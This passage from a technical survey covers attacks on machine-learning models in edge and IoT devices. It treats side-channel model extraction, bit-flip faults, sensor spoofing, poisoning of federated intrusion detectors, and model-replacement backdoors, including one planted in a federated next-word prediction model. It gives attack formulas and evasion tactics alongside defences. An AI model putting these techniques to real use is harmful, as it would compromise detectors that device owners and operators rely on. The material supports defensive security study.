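Kurian and colleagues extracted the architecture of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip built only for that purpose. Working one layer at a time, they ran guesses at the layer's settings on the chip and kept the one whose electromagnetic signal best matched the target's. This recovered layer types, filter sizes and activation functions with 99.91% accuracy, on networks as large as ResNet-50 and without a list of candidate networks to choose from. The attack requires a chip on which the attacker can run their own models, and it doesn't recover weights. The team reported the vulnerability to Google, according to NC State, their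 university. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an electromagnetic attack that recovers the same chip's inputs, which is a danger to people whose faces or medical scans it processes.

### Why a whole trained network is harder to extract than a key

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they know of no one who has recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device. The earlier papers don't contradict this, since *CSI NN* dealt with small networks, *TPUXtract* dealt with architectures, and Horvath and colleagues wrote in *BarraCUDA* that they lacked the computing resources to extract the full model.

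The earlier paper's forecasts were more confident: a well-funded company or state could complete the attack, and attacking more layers should not require more traces. The new paper finds that the number of traces rises steeply with depth. Horvath, Batina and Yarom worked on both papers, so the correction comes partly from the same researchers.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker whose perfect equipment measures the exact number of bits that change at each step. This attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but an attack on an eight-layer image classifier with 550,000 weights still left errors after 150,000 traces.

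Rounding is one reason weights are hard to recover from measurements, and it does not occur in a cipher's integer arithmetic. A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant decimal digits, and between 8 and 16 the available values are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8 and the next input is 1, weights of 0.100 and 0.101 both bring the total to 8.1016 after rounding, so measuring the total cannot distinguish them. Other inputs may distinguish them, but such collisions become more common as a neuron adds more products, because the total tends to grow.

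The data also become less varied in deeper layers, because a classifier discards detail until only the answer is left, whereas a cipher scrambles its input more at every step. If one input to a deep neuron is zero for nearly every picture, the attacker learns almost nothing about the weight on that input. Real photographs helped because they produced more varied values in the deep layers than random inputs did.

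Random networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones because they are harder to extract. In the simulation without noise, extraction failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer of the random networks, where values overflowed or shrank towards zero. The attack got much further into the trained network.

A thief may not need every weight to be exact. Many small errors vanish in later rounding, or when an activation function turns a negative number into zero. Qaiss and colleagues therefore also counted the traces needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

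| Network | Layers with weights | Number of weights | Traces for an equally accurate copy, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are nearly the same size, so depth seems to matter much more than the number of weights. Three networks are weak evidence for how the number of traces grows with depth, but the layers within VGG-11 follow the same pattern, with 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

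All of this assumes perfect measurements. With random noise of standard deviation 4, attacking the small classifier took about 200,000 traces, and 800,000 were too few when the standard deviation was 16. Qaiss and colleagues estimate the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements at 850. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet and 1.7% of the second-layer weights. The figures for a random network were 85.8% and 76.4%, but in that test the attacker was given the true earlier weights at every step, so no mistake could carry over to the next guess.

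These results suggest that extracting a gateway's model with a probe is hard, but they apply less to the glass-break sensor. The simulation used floating-point numbers, while microcontrollers mostly use 8-bit integers, and Qaiss and colleagues accept that integer models may be easier to attack. In *BarraCUDA*, extracting 8-bit weights took 300,000 traces on average, while 16-bit weights took up to 20 million, though on a different board. A microcontroller also does one thing at a time, so its signal is cleaner.

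### Changing a few bits

An attacker who can write to memory can replace the model. Secure boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware and prevents the device from starting an altered version. An attacker can still induce faults with a dip in the supply voltage, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, any of which can make a chip skip an instruction or change a stored bit. Huckelberry and colleagues describe these attacks as costly and dependent on very detailed knowledge of the chip, and the attacks often break the device.

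Flipping one bit can change a weight greatly because some bits count for far more than others. In the usual 8-bit format, the weight 3 is 00000011, and flipping the first bit gives 10000011, which is −125. The effect is even larger in 16-bit floating point, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.1 into about 6,552. A single weight that large can outweigh everything else its neuron receives.

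The same change can plant a backdoor. Suppose one input to the gateway's detector measures the share of packets with an unusual size, and its weight in the alarm score is 3. Normal traffic contains no such packets, so the input is 0 and the weight has no effect. After the weight is flipped to −125, the detector works as before on normal traffic and most attacks, but a botnet that adds packets of that size lowers its alarm score and avoids detection.

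Choosing the right bits is the difficult part. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan published a search method that uses the model's gradients to find the most damaging bits to flip, and flips them one at a time. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 69.8% to 0.1%. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The search requires the model's weights, so an attacker has to obtain the model first.

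Rakin and colleagues had in mind Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. It requires no physical contact. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated it on a graphics card in *GPUHammer* (2025), where one flipped bit reduced a network's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. But they used an Nvidia A6000, a card for workstations and servers, and they describe a danger to customers who share a processor. A microcontroller usually keeps its weights in flash memory, where Rowhammer doesn't apply. This evidence therefore shows a risk to data centres at least as much as to edge devices.

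Attacks with lasers or voltage dips require physical access to a device and alter only that device. The owner of a gateway gains little by ruining their own detector, so these attacks make more sense against a camera on a public street or a sensor on a factory wall. Some microcontrollers also have error-correcting memory that repairs one wrong bit per word and detects two, which would probably undo a few scattered bit flips.

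### From one opened device to a fleet

An attacker who copies the model from one gateway may learn things that apply to all the others. The usual argument is that every device has the same weights, so extracting them from one device gives the attacker full knowledge of them, and attacks built with that knowledge work on every device.

The gateways use the same weights. In federated averaging, the server sends the same model to every client it selects, and a maker who trains the model centrally would normally install one version on the whole fleet. Giving each household a different model would weaken the argument, but the maker would then have to train and test many models.

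Whether extraction gives full knowledge depends on the method. Reading unprotected memory does. Side channels have not yet done so for a realistic trained network, though a partial copy is already useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had extracted and retrained the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they had, the fewer pictures they needed, and the more often adversarial examples made on the copy also fooled the original. (A gateway that takes part in training receives the model anyway.)

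An attacker with an exact copy of the model can test an input privately and know what every gateway will output, provided the same numbers reach the model. The attacker can't count on this, because the botnet's packets mix with each household's own traffic, and a pattern that passes as normal in a quiet home may stand out in a busy one. A camera's input also varies with light and angle. If the copy is only approximate, success also depends on the attack method. AutoAttack's images made for Costa and Pinto's 32-bit model also worked against the 8-bit one, but most of DeepFool's did not.

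The central detector is also a shared model, so an attacker who finds traffic that it accepts may get that traffic past it in every home. But the attacker has to find it by sending queries, and the maker can watch for suspicious series of them. A copy learned from queries alone is also imperfect. In one study that Huckelberry and colleagues cite, copies of two TinyML models made this way reached 90% and 69% accuracy. An attacker who has copied a gateway's model can make millions of attempts in private. If the attack succeeds, the maker can fix the central detector in one place but has to update a million gateways.

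This danger is easy to miss in the severity scores that Huckelberry and colleagues assign:

| Attack | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Learning the model from queries | 4.2 |
| Side-channel measurement | 4.2 |
| Reading memory through a port | 4.6 |
| Inducing faults | 5.7 |
| Overwriting memory through a port | 6.1 |

The scores for copying a model are low because the attacker needs physical access and a copy harms only confidentiality. Faults and overwriting score higher because they can also stop the device or falsify its output. The formula has no entry for the number of identical devices. It has one for harm that spreads beyond the attacked component, but changing it would raise a score of 4.2 only to 4.9. The ranking is reasonable for a single device but should be nearly reversed for a fleet, because a copied model helps the attacker against every gateway, while a laser disrupts only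 one.

An attacker also pays for physical access only once. If opening a gateway and copying its model cost 5,000 dollars, that would be half a cent per gateway across a million gateways running the same model. Later attacks could be made over the internet. The same formula would give a score of 5.9 to an otherwise identical attack that worked over a network.

### What protection costs

Defences against side channels are designed to break the link between the weights and the signal. In shuffling, the chip does its multiplications in a different random order each time, so the attacker can no longer tell which moment in the signal corresponds to which weight. Shuffling is practical on a chip that does its multiplications one by one, but the Edge TPU does many at once and gives developers no control over the order.

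Masking splits each secret number into random parts. To multiply a weight of 7 by 3, the chip might pick 52 at random, write 7 as 52 − 45, and compute 156 − 135 = 21. Next time it picks another number, so neither part on its own reveals the weight. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and the activation functions need more complex methods.

Published measurements of masking's overhead vary widely. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a basic version for AES that either doubles computing time or needs more than 64 KB of memory for tables. The glass-break sensor might have room for those tables, depending on how much memory its model uses. They also cite a worst case of over seven times the computing time and eleven times the memory. A program that used 60 KB would then need 660 KB, more than the sensor's 640 KB. Randomly varying the supply voltage appears to add less overhead,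 and in one test it protected a cipher against attackers who had 200,000 traces. Ordinary microcontrollers don't yet support it.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, found a way to protect Edge TPUs that customers already own. They train several versions of each layer, pushing the versions' weights apart and ensuring that any combination works. The device picks one version of each layer at random for every input. The chip cannot execute conditional branches, so for some layers it has to compute every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

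| Network | Protection | Change in accuracy | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 2 versions of both layers | +0.6 points | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| Digit recogniser | 8 versions of both layers | −0.5 points | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| Small photo classifier | 2 versions of every layer | −0.5 points | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet for the Edge TPU | 3 versions of the first two layers | −0.3 points | 3.2× | 1.04× |

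Accuracy hardly changes, but running time at least doubles. EfficientNet's rose from 20 to 62 milliseconds, which is probably acceptable on a gateway but might be too slow for a fast camera.

How much security this buys is less clear. Kurian and colleagues used a standard leakage test that compares the signal for one fixed input with the signal for random inputs:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f + \sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

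Here $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $N$ are the mean, the variance and the number of traces for the fixed ($f$) and random ($r$) inputs. A $t$ score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions increases the variance and so lowers $t$. With two versions, the score for the second layer of the digit recogniser fell from 312 to 101, but the score for the first layer fell only from 155 to 152. The team attribute the first layer's score to its inputs, which this method does not hide.

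A stronger setting, with eight versions much further apart, brought most of the second layer's signal below 4.5 and lowered the first layer's peak to 42. But that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 20,000 traces, the unprotected first layer would peak at only about 69, so the improvement is smaller than the drop from 155 to 42 suggests. The team did not try to steal the weights from a protected chip. An attacker who can read the memory doesn't have to measure anything, because all the versions are stored there.

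## Data from sensors and networks that nobody vouches for

An attacker can affect a gateway's model without opening the device or sending anything to the maker's server, by going through the sensors and networks that supply the model's data, which may be easier to reach. A data source is untrusted when whoever runs the model cannot verify that its readings are accurate. Nearly every sensor outside a laboratory is untrusted in this sense, including many that work perfectly.

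Suppose the gateway maker also sells thermometers for shop freezers, and a model learns from their readings how a healthy freezer behaves. The readings can mislead it in different ways:

| Problem | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False reading from an honest sensor | Somebody holds an ice pack against the thermometer | A second thermometer elsewhere in the freezer |
| False report from a compromised sensor | Malware reports −18 °C whatever the thermometer measures | A second thermometer, or evidence of what software the first one runs |
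| True but unrepresentative reading | All the readings come from winter, when the compressor hardly works | A record of when and where the readings were taken |

Data can be unrepresentative without any attack. Readings collected only in winter can all be correct, so checking them one at a time will not reveal that the other seasons are missing. A server that compares devices can also wrongly flag genuine differences of this kind as an attack.

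### What a signature proves

Signing the data seems an obvious remedy, but it starts too late. Let $x$ be the freezer's temperature, $a$ whatever the attacker adds at the sensor (the ice pack), and $\varepsilon$ the ordinary measurement error. The sensor measures

$$m = x + a + \varepsilon$$

and signs $m$. A valid signature tells the gateway that the number it received is the number the sensor signed. It reveals nothing about $a$, and a hijacked sensor can sign a false number with its genuine key.

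*PoisonCatcher* (2024), a study of falsified data in industrial IoT, notes that industrial protocols typically check only whether data arrived intact. It lists several ways to corrupt the data before it is sent, including electromagnetic interference, changes to the sensor's surroundings and hijacked firmware.

Signatures do stop tampering in transit. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which proposes a detector for falsified medical readings, assumes an attacker who intercepts unencrypted hospital traffic, takes over a gateway or imitates a Bluetooth or Zigbee sensor. Signing readings inside the sensor would defeat the interception and the imitation, but it would defeat the hijacked gateway only if another machine checks the signatures. The signed message also needs a timestamp or counter, because an old reading still carries a valid signature when an attacker resends it. Dang and colleagues list such replayed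 readings among the dangers specific to IoT systems.

### Deceiving a sensor through its physics

A sensor turns a physical effect into a voltage, and it often responds to effects its designers did not intend. Sensor spoofing exploits these unintended responses. In *Light Commands*, the best-known example, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the microphones of voice assistants and varied its brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The microphones produced the signal they would have produced for sound. The attack worked at up to 110 metres, and from one building to another. The attacker needed a line of sight to the microphone but no access to the device or its network.

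Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is open to a more direct attack because it expects light. If a pulse returns after time $t$, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo from 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds. An attacker whose own pulse reaches the sensor after 67 nanoseconds creates a point 10 metres away. Firing many pulses very rapidly has the opposite effect, because the false echoes displace the real ones and the object disappears.

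Earlier lidar attacks mostly worked in controlled surroundings. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, built equipment that finds a moving car's lidar, tracks it and keeps the laser aimed at it, and they attacked from as far as 110 metres. Their method for hiding objects succeeded at least 96% of the time against a car driving at 60 km/h, down to a braking distance of 20 metres. It also worked against newer lidars that mark their pulses to recognise them, but only if the attacker knew the timing of the lidar's scan.

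Checking one sensor against another makes such attacks harder if the sensors depend on different physics or are in different places. For instance, a voice reaches every microphone on a speaker, while a narrow beam reaches only one. The protection depends on how the system combines the readings. Suppose the glass-break sensor also has a vibration detector. If the alarm requires both, an attacker has to fool both to cause a false alarm but can prevent a real one by blinding either. If either can trigger the alarm, an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling one but has to blind both to prevent a real one. The system can instead report any disagreement as a fault, which forces the attacker to deceive both sensors consistently. However, this gives the attacker an easy way to cause nuisance faults, and sensors will sometimes disagree even without an attack.

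Spoofing is weak evidence that running models at the edge is more dangerous, because the sensor has to be out in the world wherever the model runs. The laser attack worked on those voice assistants even though most of their speech recognition ran in data centres. The difference between the central detector and one at the edge is clearer when the false readings also become training data.

### Learning what is normal without labels

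In supervised learning, someone labels each example as benign or malicious. Nobody can do this for traffic that never leaves a household, and labeled examples of old malware would not show what new malware looks like. A common approach is to train only on what the devices do and treat that as normal.

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, built a detector for home gateways on this principle. It works as follows:

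1. The gateway recognises what type of device each plug or camera is. Every type has its own model.
2. It reduces each packet to a symbol that records seven properties, including direction, length, protocol and the time since the previous packet.
3. A small recurrent neural network estimates the probability of each symbol from the 20 before it.
4. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous. The gateway raises an alarm if more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.
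5. Gateways that have a device of the same type retrain its model jointly by federated averaging.

The tests of DÏoT used Mirai, the malware behind the 2016 outages. DÏoT detected 95.6% of the attack traffic from five infected devices, after 257 milliseconds on average. It raised no false alarms during a week with 14 devices in real homes. Federated training across 15 gateways lowered the detection rate only slightly, from 95.6% for a centrally trained model to 94.1%. When the malware was only waiting for commands, DÏoT detected it in just a third of cases.

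Learning without labels requires clean traffic at the start. DÏoT assumes that devices are uncompromised when first sold and that attackers need some time to find a way in. In a test with smart plugs, less than 25 hours of traffic eliminated false alarms, or about 2.5 hours per gateway with ten gateways. DÏoT also assumes that the gateways are honest.

The clean start protects only the first version of the model. The gateways retrain regularly, and by the time they do, attackers may have found a vulnerability. The team acknowledged this danger and suggested filtering suspicious traffic out of the training data on the gateway. But the filter depends on the same definition of normal behaviour that the attacker is trying to change.

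In a simplified case, a malicious packet follows a certain sequence of packets 2 times in 100. A model that has learned these frequencies accurately gives it a probability of 0.02, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so the packet counts as normal. The model may learn later packets in the malicious sequence even more easily. No healthy device produces the packets that precede them, so the malware supplies the only examples of what comes next.

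### Poison that passes through an honest gateway

Two years later, some of the same researchers attacked their own system in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020). Their attacker controls only IoT devices, such as a home weather station, and not the gateways. These devices mix a little Mirai traffic into their normal communication. The gateway records the mixture, trains on it correctly and sends the server an update that accurately reflects its data. The malware's traffic pattern becomes the backdoor, so an attack needs no additional trigger.

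The attacker has to choose the dose carefully. Nguyen and colleagues express it as the ratio of malicious to benign data:

$$\text{poison rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{malicious}}|}{|D_{\text{benign}}|}$$

If an attacker injects too many malicious packets, the gateway raises an alarm and keeps the traffic out of the training data. On traffic from five types of device, the alarm went off at an average poisoning rate of about 37%, when malicious packets made up roughly 27% of the total. This is well below the alarm threshold of half, probably because a malicious packet also makes the next benign one look improbable, as an example in the DÏoT paper shows.

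In the main experiment, 100 simulated gateways each had about 3,000 packets from a weather station. With a poison rate of 35% on 20 of the gateways, the shared model classified all of the malicious traffic as normal and still classified all benign traffic correctly. The model detected some of the malicious traffic only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had a compromised device.

The malicious data from the 20 gateways equalled about 7% of all benign traffic. All 100 gateways receive the resulting model, so the malware can then operate undetected in the 80 homes where the attacker controlled nothing.

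### What the server can do about it

The server can look for poisoning only in the updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested two defences that do this, each with 25 of 100 gateways poisoned.

The first defence sorts the models into two groups by their distance from each other and discards the smaller group. It caught the attack at a poison rate of 30%. At 20%, the poisoned models were close enough to the honest ones to avoid being discarded, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all of the malicious traffic. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore evade it by lowering the poison rate.

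The second defence shrinks unusually large updates to a fixed limit and adds random noise to the average. The backdoor still worked completely after four rounds, at poison rates of 20% and above. At the highest noise level, the model also classified only 94.2% of benign traffic correctly, a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The DÏoT team had calculated that a rate of 0.67% would mean about eight alarms a day in their test homes, so 5.8% would mean about 70.

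*FLAME* (2021), a later system from several of the same researchers, did much better by combining these defences. It removes outlying updates, limits the rest to the median size in that round and adds noise in proportion to this limit. In one test on IoT traffic, 80 of 200 clients used varying poison rates between 5% and 20% to make their models hard to distinguish from honest ones. Filtering alone failed completely, but with all three steps the final model accepted none of the malicious traffic and all of the benign traffic. The result should also hold against an attacker who controls only a weather station, because the attacker in the test had the stronger position of controlling the clients themselves.

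FLAME fails once the attacker controls more than half of the clients. It can also reject honest clients. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that used handwriting images instead of network traffic, FLAME wrongly flagged 39.3% of honest clients.

Another approach gives the server a small set of trusted traffic. The server trains a reference model on it and places less trust in clients whose models behave differently. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested several such defences on three collections of network traffic, again with an attacker who controls clients. Against a strong trigger, meaning a large change to the traffic's measured features, the defences made no useful difference on two of the collections. On one of these, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time with or without them. On the third, they reduced its success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%.

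Weak triggers were easier to suppress. For the smallest trigger reported, the best defence lowered the attack's success rate from 40% to 10%. Tusar and Sazid also found that telling the server the attacker's exact trigger reduced the success rate from 49% to 12%. They suspect that earlier studies reported good results because their defences had this information, which a real maker would not have. They did not test FLAME, so its good result on IoT traffic is still supported mainly by its own developers' experiments.

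### How near, how many and for how long

The 2020 attack shows that someone can poison federated training without controlling any clients. Whether this is practical depends on how many devices the attacker must compromise, how they do it and how long the effect lasts.

Mirai infects devices over the network, often by trying default passwords, so the attacker does not have to be nearby. An attacker can also connect their own device to a gateway, but this poisons only one household's data at a time.

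DÏoT trains a separate model for each type of device, so the attacker needs 20% of the homes with that type, not 20% of all homes. If 20,000 of a million customers own a particular weather station, that means 4,000 homes instead of 200,000. The averaging rule may lower the number further, because it gives more weight to gateways with more data, and a hijacked device can produce extra normal-looking traffic. The experiment did not test this, since all its gateways had about the same amount of data.

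The attack needs little malicious traffic from each home. The 14 devices in the DÏoT homes each sent about 970 packets an hour on average, so 3,000 packets is roughly three hours of traffic from one device. A poison rate of 20% adds 600 malicious packets, or about 200 an hour. An infected device that scans for new victims sends more than 700 a second, so the malware has to send far more slowly than that. It would have to do so for only about a month if the gateways trained once a week, because the attack took three or four rounds in the experiments.

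The attack is harder than the small amount of poison implies, because the attacker must first infect thousands of devices in people's homes while a detector monitors them. In the DÏoT tests, the detector always noticed the commands that Mirai sends before it infects a device. It needed about 223 packets to do so, and Mirai sends around 900 at this stage. Nguyen and colleagues start from devices that are already compromised and do not explain how the attacker avoids detection. The attacker could plausibly use devices infected before their owners installed a gateway, or break in with malware that is harder to detect.

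It is also unclear how long the backdoor survives once the malicious traffic stops, because the 2020 experiments did not examine this. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), Zhang, Panda and colleagues note that backdoors in federated models often fade when the attacker stops sending poisoned updates, because updates from honest participants overwrite the weights that carry them. Their method roughly doubles a backdoor's lifetime by using weights that honest participants' updates rarely change. An attacker who controls only a weather station cannot choose the weights this way, so clean traffic would probably remove the backdoor eventually.

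But the attacker has little reason to stop. The compromised devices remain in the homes, and once the model accepts their malicious traffic, the gateway no longer filters it out of the training data. The devices can then send more of it without raising an alarm, so the backdoor should be easier to maintain than it was to plant.

### The same poison in a central training set

To poison the laboratory traffic used to train the central detector, an attacker would have to compromise a device in the laboratory, perhaps before the maker buys it. If the maker collected customers' traffic instead, training in a data centre would not by itself prevent poisoning.

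In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) tested central training of a detector on labelled traffic, some of it supplied by outsiders. The attacker can contribute only correctly labelled benign traffic, and the victim gets all the malicious examples from trusted sources.

The attacker inserts short bursts of extra packets into the benign traffic. The detector uses statistics about packets, such as their average size and variation in timing, rather than the individual packets, and the bursts shift these statistics in a distinctive way. The model learns that traffic with this signature is benign. When the attacker later adds the same bursts to an attack, the model classifies the attack as benign too.

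When poisoned traffic made up 2% of the training data, the backdoor worked against 92% to 98% of the traffic in three kinds of IoT attack. In most tests, the attacker controlled one device out of nine. For Mirai, the backdoor worked against only 39% of the traffic, even though the attacker could use traffic from all the devices. Chathoth and Lee think this is because the Mirai data set was small and each device contributed few packets. By comparison, an attacker who could relabel malicious examples as benign had to change 15% to 80% of the labels in the IoT data to get every attack through.

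The added packets caused no warnings in Wireshark, a standard program for examining traffic. A method that looks for poisoned examples by grouping the neural network's internal activations also failed to separate them from clean ones. Engineers with access to the raw data could still try other checks.

In these results, the danger comes more from where the data originates than from where the model is trained. Federated learning increases that danger because it depends on customers' own data and rules out inspecting it.

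### Models that keep adapting

A maker could train the model on laboratory traffic and then let each gateway adjust it to its own household. This is attractive because homes differ and people buy new devices, but it also means that every input the model classifies may change how it classifies the next one.

Consider a gateway that tracks how much data a camera uploads each day. It compares the day's upload $x_t$ with a baseline $b_t$, raises an alarm if the excess is more than 20 MB, and then updates the baseline:

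$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,(x_t - b_t)$$

The camera normally uploads 100 MB a day. If malware suddenly sends 200 MB of stolen video a day, the gateway detects it immediately. If the malware instead keeps total uploads exactly 20 MB above the baseline each day, the gateway raises no alarm and the baseline rises by 2 MB a day. After 100 days, the gateway treats 300 MB as normal. Once the malware stops, the baseline takes about 22 days to fall to within 20 MB of its original value. In this simple model, clean data reverse the poisoning much faster than the attacker caused it. A neural network may recover more slowly or less completely.

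Some models adapt much faster, to the inputs they are judging at that moment. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. In a simple version, the model rescales each feature by the mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of the current batch of inputs:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

Suppose the gateway scores ten connections at a time on a single feature and raises an alarm when $\hat{x}$ exceeds 2. Nine ordinary connections have the value 1 and the malware has 5. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, so the malware scores 3 and sets off the alarm. Now the attacker replaces two of the ordinary connections with harmless ones that have the value 9. The mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to about 3.2. The malware's score falls to 0.6, although its traffic is unchanged, and the planted connections score 1.9, which is also below the threshold.

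Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect on real networks in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They made a model misclassify unaltered images by adding a small proportion of malicious images to the same batch. The attack worked against six adaptation methods. A model with fixed weights and fixed scaling doesn't have this weakness because it classifies each image separately.

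These were image benchmarks. A data centre that adapts its models this way would have the same problem, and might be even more exposed if one batch contained inputs from several customers. Makers of edge devices have a stronger reason to use adaptation, however, because each device faces its own conditions and they cannot easily retrain a model for every home.

A gateway can limit the damage by keeping a copy of its original model and not letting the current one drift too far from it. This limit would have stopped the camera's baseline long before it reached 300 MB, but it would also block legitimate changes, such as those in a device's traffic after a firmware update. DÏoT handles this by comparing alarms across homes. If many gateways report the same type of device within a short time, the server can cancel the alarm and have the gateways relearn what is normal. But a fast-spreading infection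 would produce the same pattern, and relearning would then teach every gateway to accept the malicious traffic. DÏoT therefore suggests that a human expert confirm the cancellation, perhaps after asking the manufacturer whether it has released an update.

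## Training on devices the operator does not control

When a maker trains a model on gateways instead of in its own data centre, its engineers no longer choose the data, run the training code or decide who gets the model. The server cannot inspect the traffic used for training or confirm that the training program produced the updates, and it has to send the current model to every gateway it selects, including any that an attacker controls.

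*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls one or a few clients. On those clients, the attacker can choose the training data, change the training procedure, edit the finished weights before sending them, and change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot control the server's averaging or the honest clients. By contrast, someone who poisons a central training set controls some of the data but not how it is used in training. The central detector receives no updates from households, so an attacker would have to break into the maker's training servers to gain the same control over training.

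### Replacing the model in one round

Federated averaging adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose the attacker controls client $a$ and wants the next shared model to be $X$, a version with a backdoor. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{n_a}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n_a}\,\Delta_k$$

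The attacker doesn't know the last term. Late in training it tends to be small, because the honest clients have little left to correct and their updates partly cancel, so the attacker can ignore it and send

$$\Delta_a \approx \frac{n}{n_a}(X - w_t)$$

The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ from the current shared model and submits the difference between the two, multiplied by $n/n_a$. Averaging then divides by the same factor, so the shared model becomes roughly $X$. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes the attack in this form. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a slightly different averaging formula, and suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round and test the resulting model.

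If a model has a single weight and ten clients hold equal amounts of data, an attacker who controls one client can shift the weight by 0.3 by sending an update of 3.0. The other nine clients send updates of about 0, so the mean is about 3.0/10 = 0.3.

In the original image experiment, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars with a chosen feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training. An attacker who only poisoned the data on that client failed to plant the backdoor.

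Model replacement also worked much better than data poisoning for attackers who took part repeatedly. On images, controlling 1% of the clients gave the same result as poisoning the data of 20%. In a second experiment, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word. The attacker wanted the model to end a certain sentence with a chosen word, and controlling 0.01% of the users was enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning required far more users in this test, although the paper gives the share as 0.5% (400 of 80,000) in its introduction and 2.5% in its results.

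### A limit on the size of updates

These attacks faced a server that averaged whatever it received. The simplest defence is to shrink any update whose length exceeds a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 0.5, the attacker's 3.0 becomes 0.5, and the shared weight moves by 0.05 a round. Reaching 0.3 takes six rounds if the server selects the attacker every time and the honest clients don't pull the weight back; otherwise it takes longer or doesn't happen. In the gateway fleet, an attacker with ten of the 1,000 gateways in a round could shift the shared weight by at most 0.005.

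Limiting how far each update can move the model slows an attacker down but doesn't identify them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes this defence and the obvious response, which is to train the backdoored model under the same limit. The attacker then searches for the best backdoor within the limit, rather than scaling down an update designed to exceed it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a similar method against servers that check for unusual updates, adding a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises such updates.

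Even with a limit on the length of updates, a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has if the server weights updates by the amounts clients report. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, but one claims nine times its actual amount. That client then carries half the total weight, and its update of length 0.5 moves the shared model by 0.25 instead of 0.05. The server therefore also has to limit how much data a client can claim.

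Enlarging a malicious update does not always help the attacker much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 raised a backdoor's success only slightly and made the model less accurate.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that the size limit protected a model about as well as more elaborate defences against attacks that try to lower its overall accuracy. With 1% of clients compromised, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. These results don't cover backdoors. Two of the researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they knew the practical constraints but also had an interest in the outcome.

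### Why a false update is stronger than false data

Poisoned data reach the shared model only through the training program, which restricts what they can do. Take a simple detector that learns from labelled examples, with one weight $w$ on a feature $x$ between 0 and 1. For the usual logistic loss, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of an attack and $y$ is the label, 0 or 1. The gradient always lies between −1 and 1. If the program takes 20 steps of size 0.01, the weight cannot move by more than 0.2, whatever traffic the attacker invents. Averaged over ten clients, that is 0.02, whereas the attacker who wrote 3.0 directly into the update got 0.3.

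An attacker who poisons training data also has less control over the direction of the update, because each example changes many weights at once, in proportions that depend on its features. An attacker who writes the update directly can set each weight separately, and, as Dang and colleagues note, the result need not correspond to any real data set. A limit on the size of updates removes the most obvious advantage of a false update, but the attacker still has this greater control over direction.

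Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the difference with plain averaging and very few compromised clients:

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
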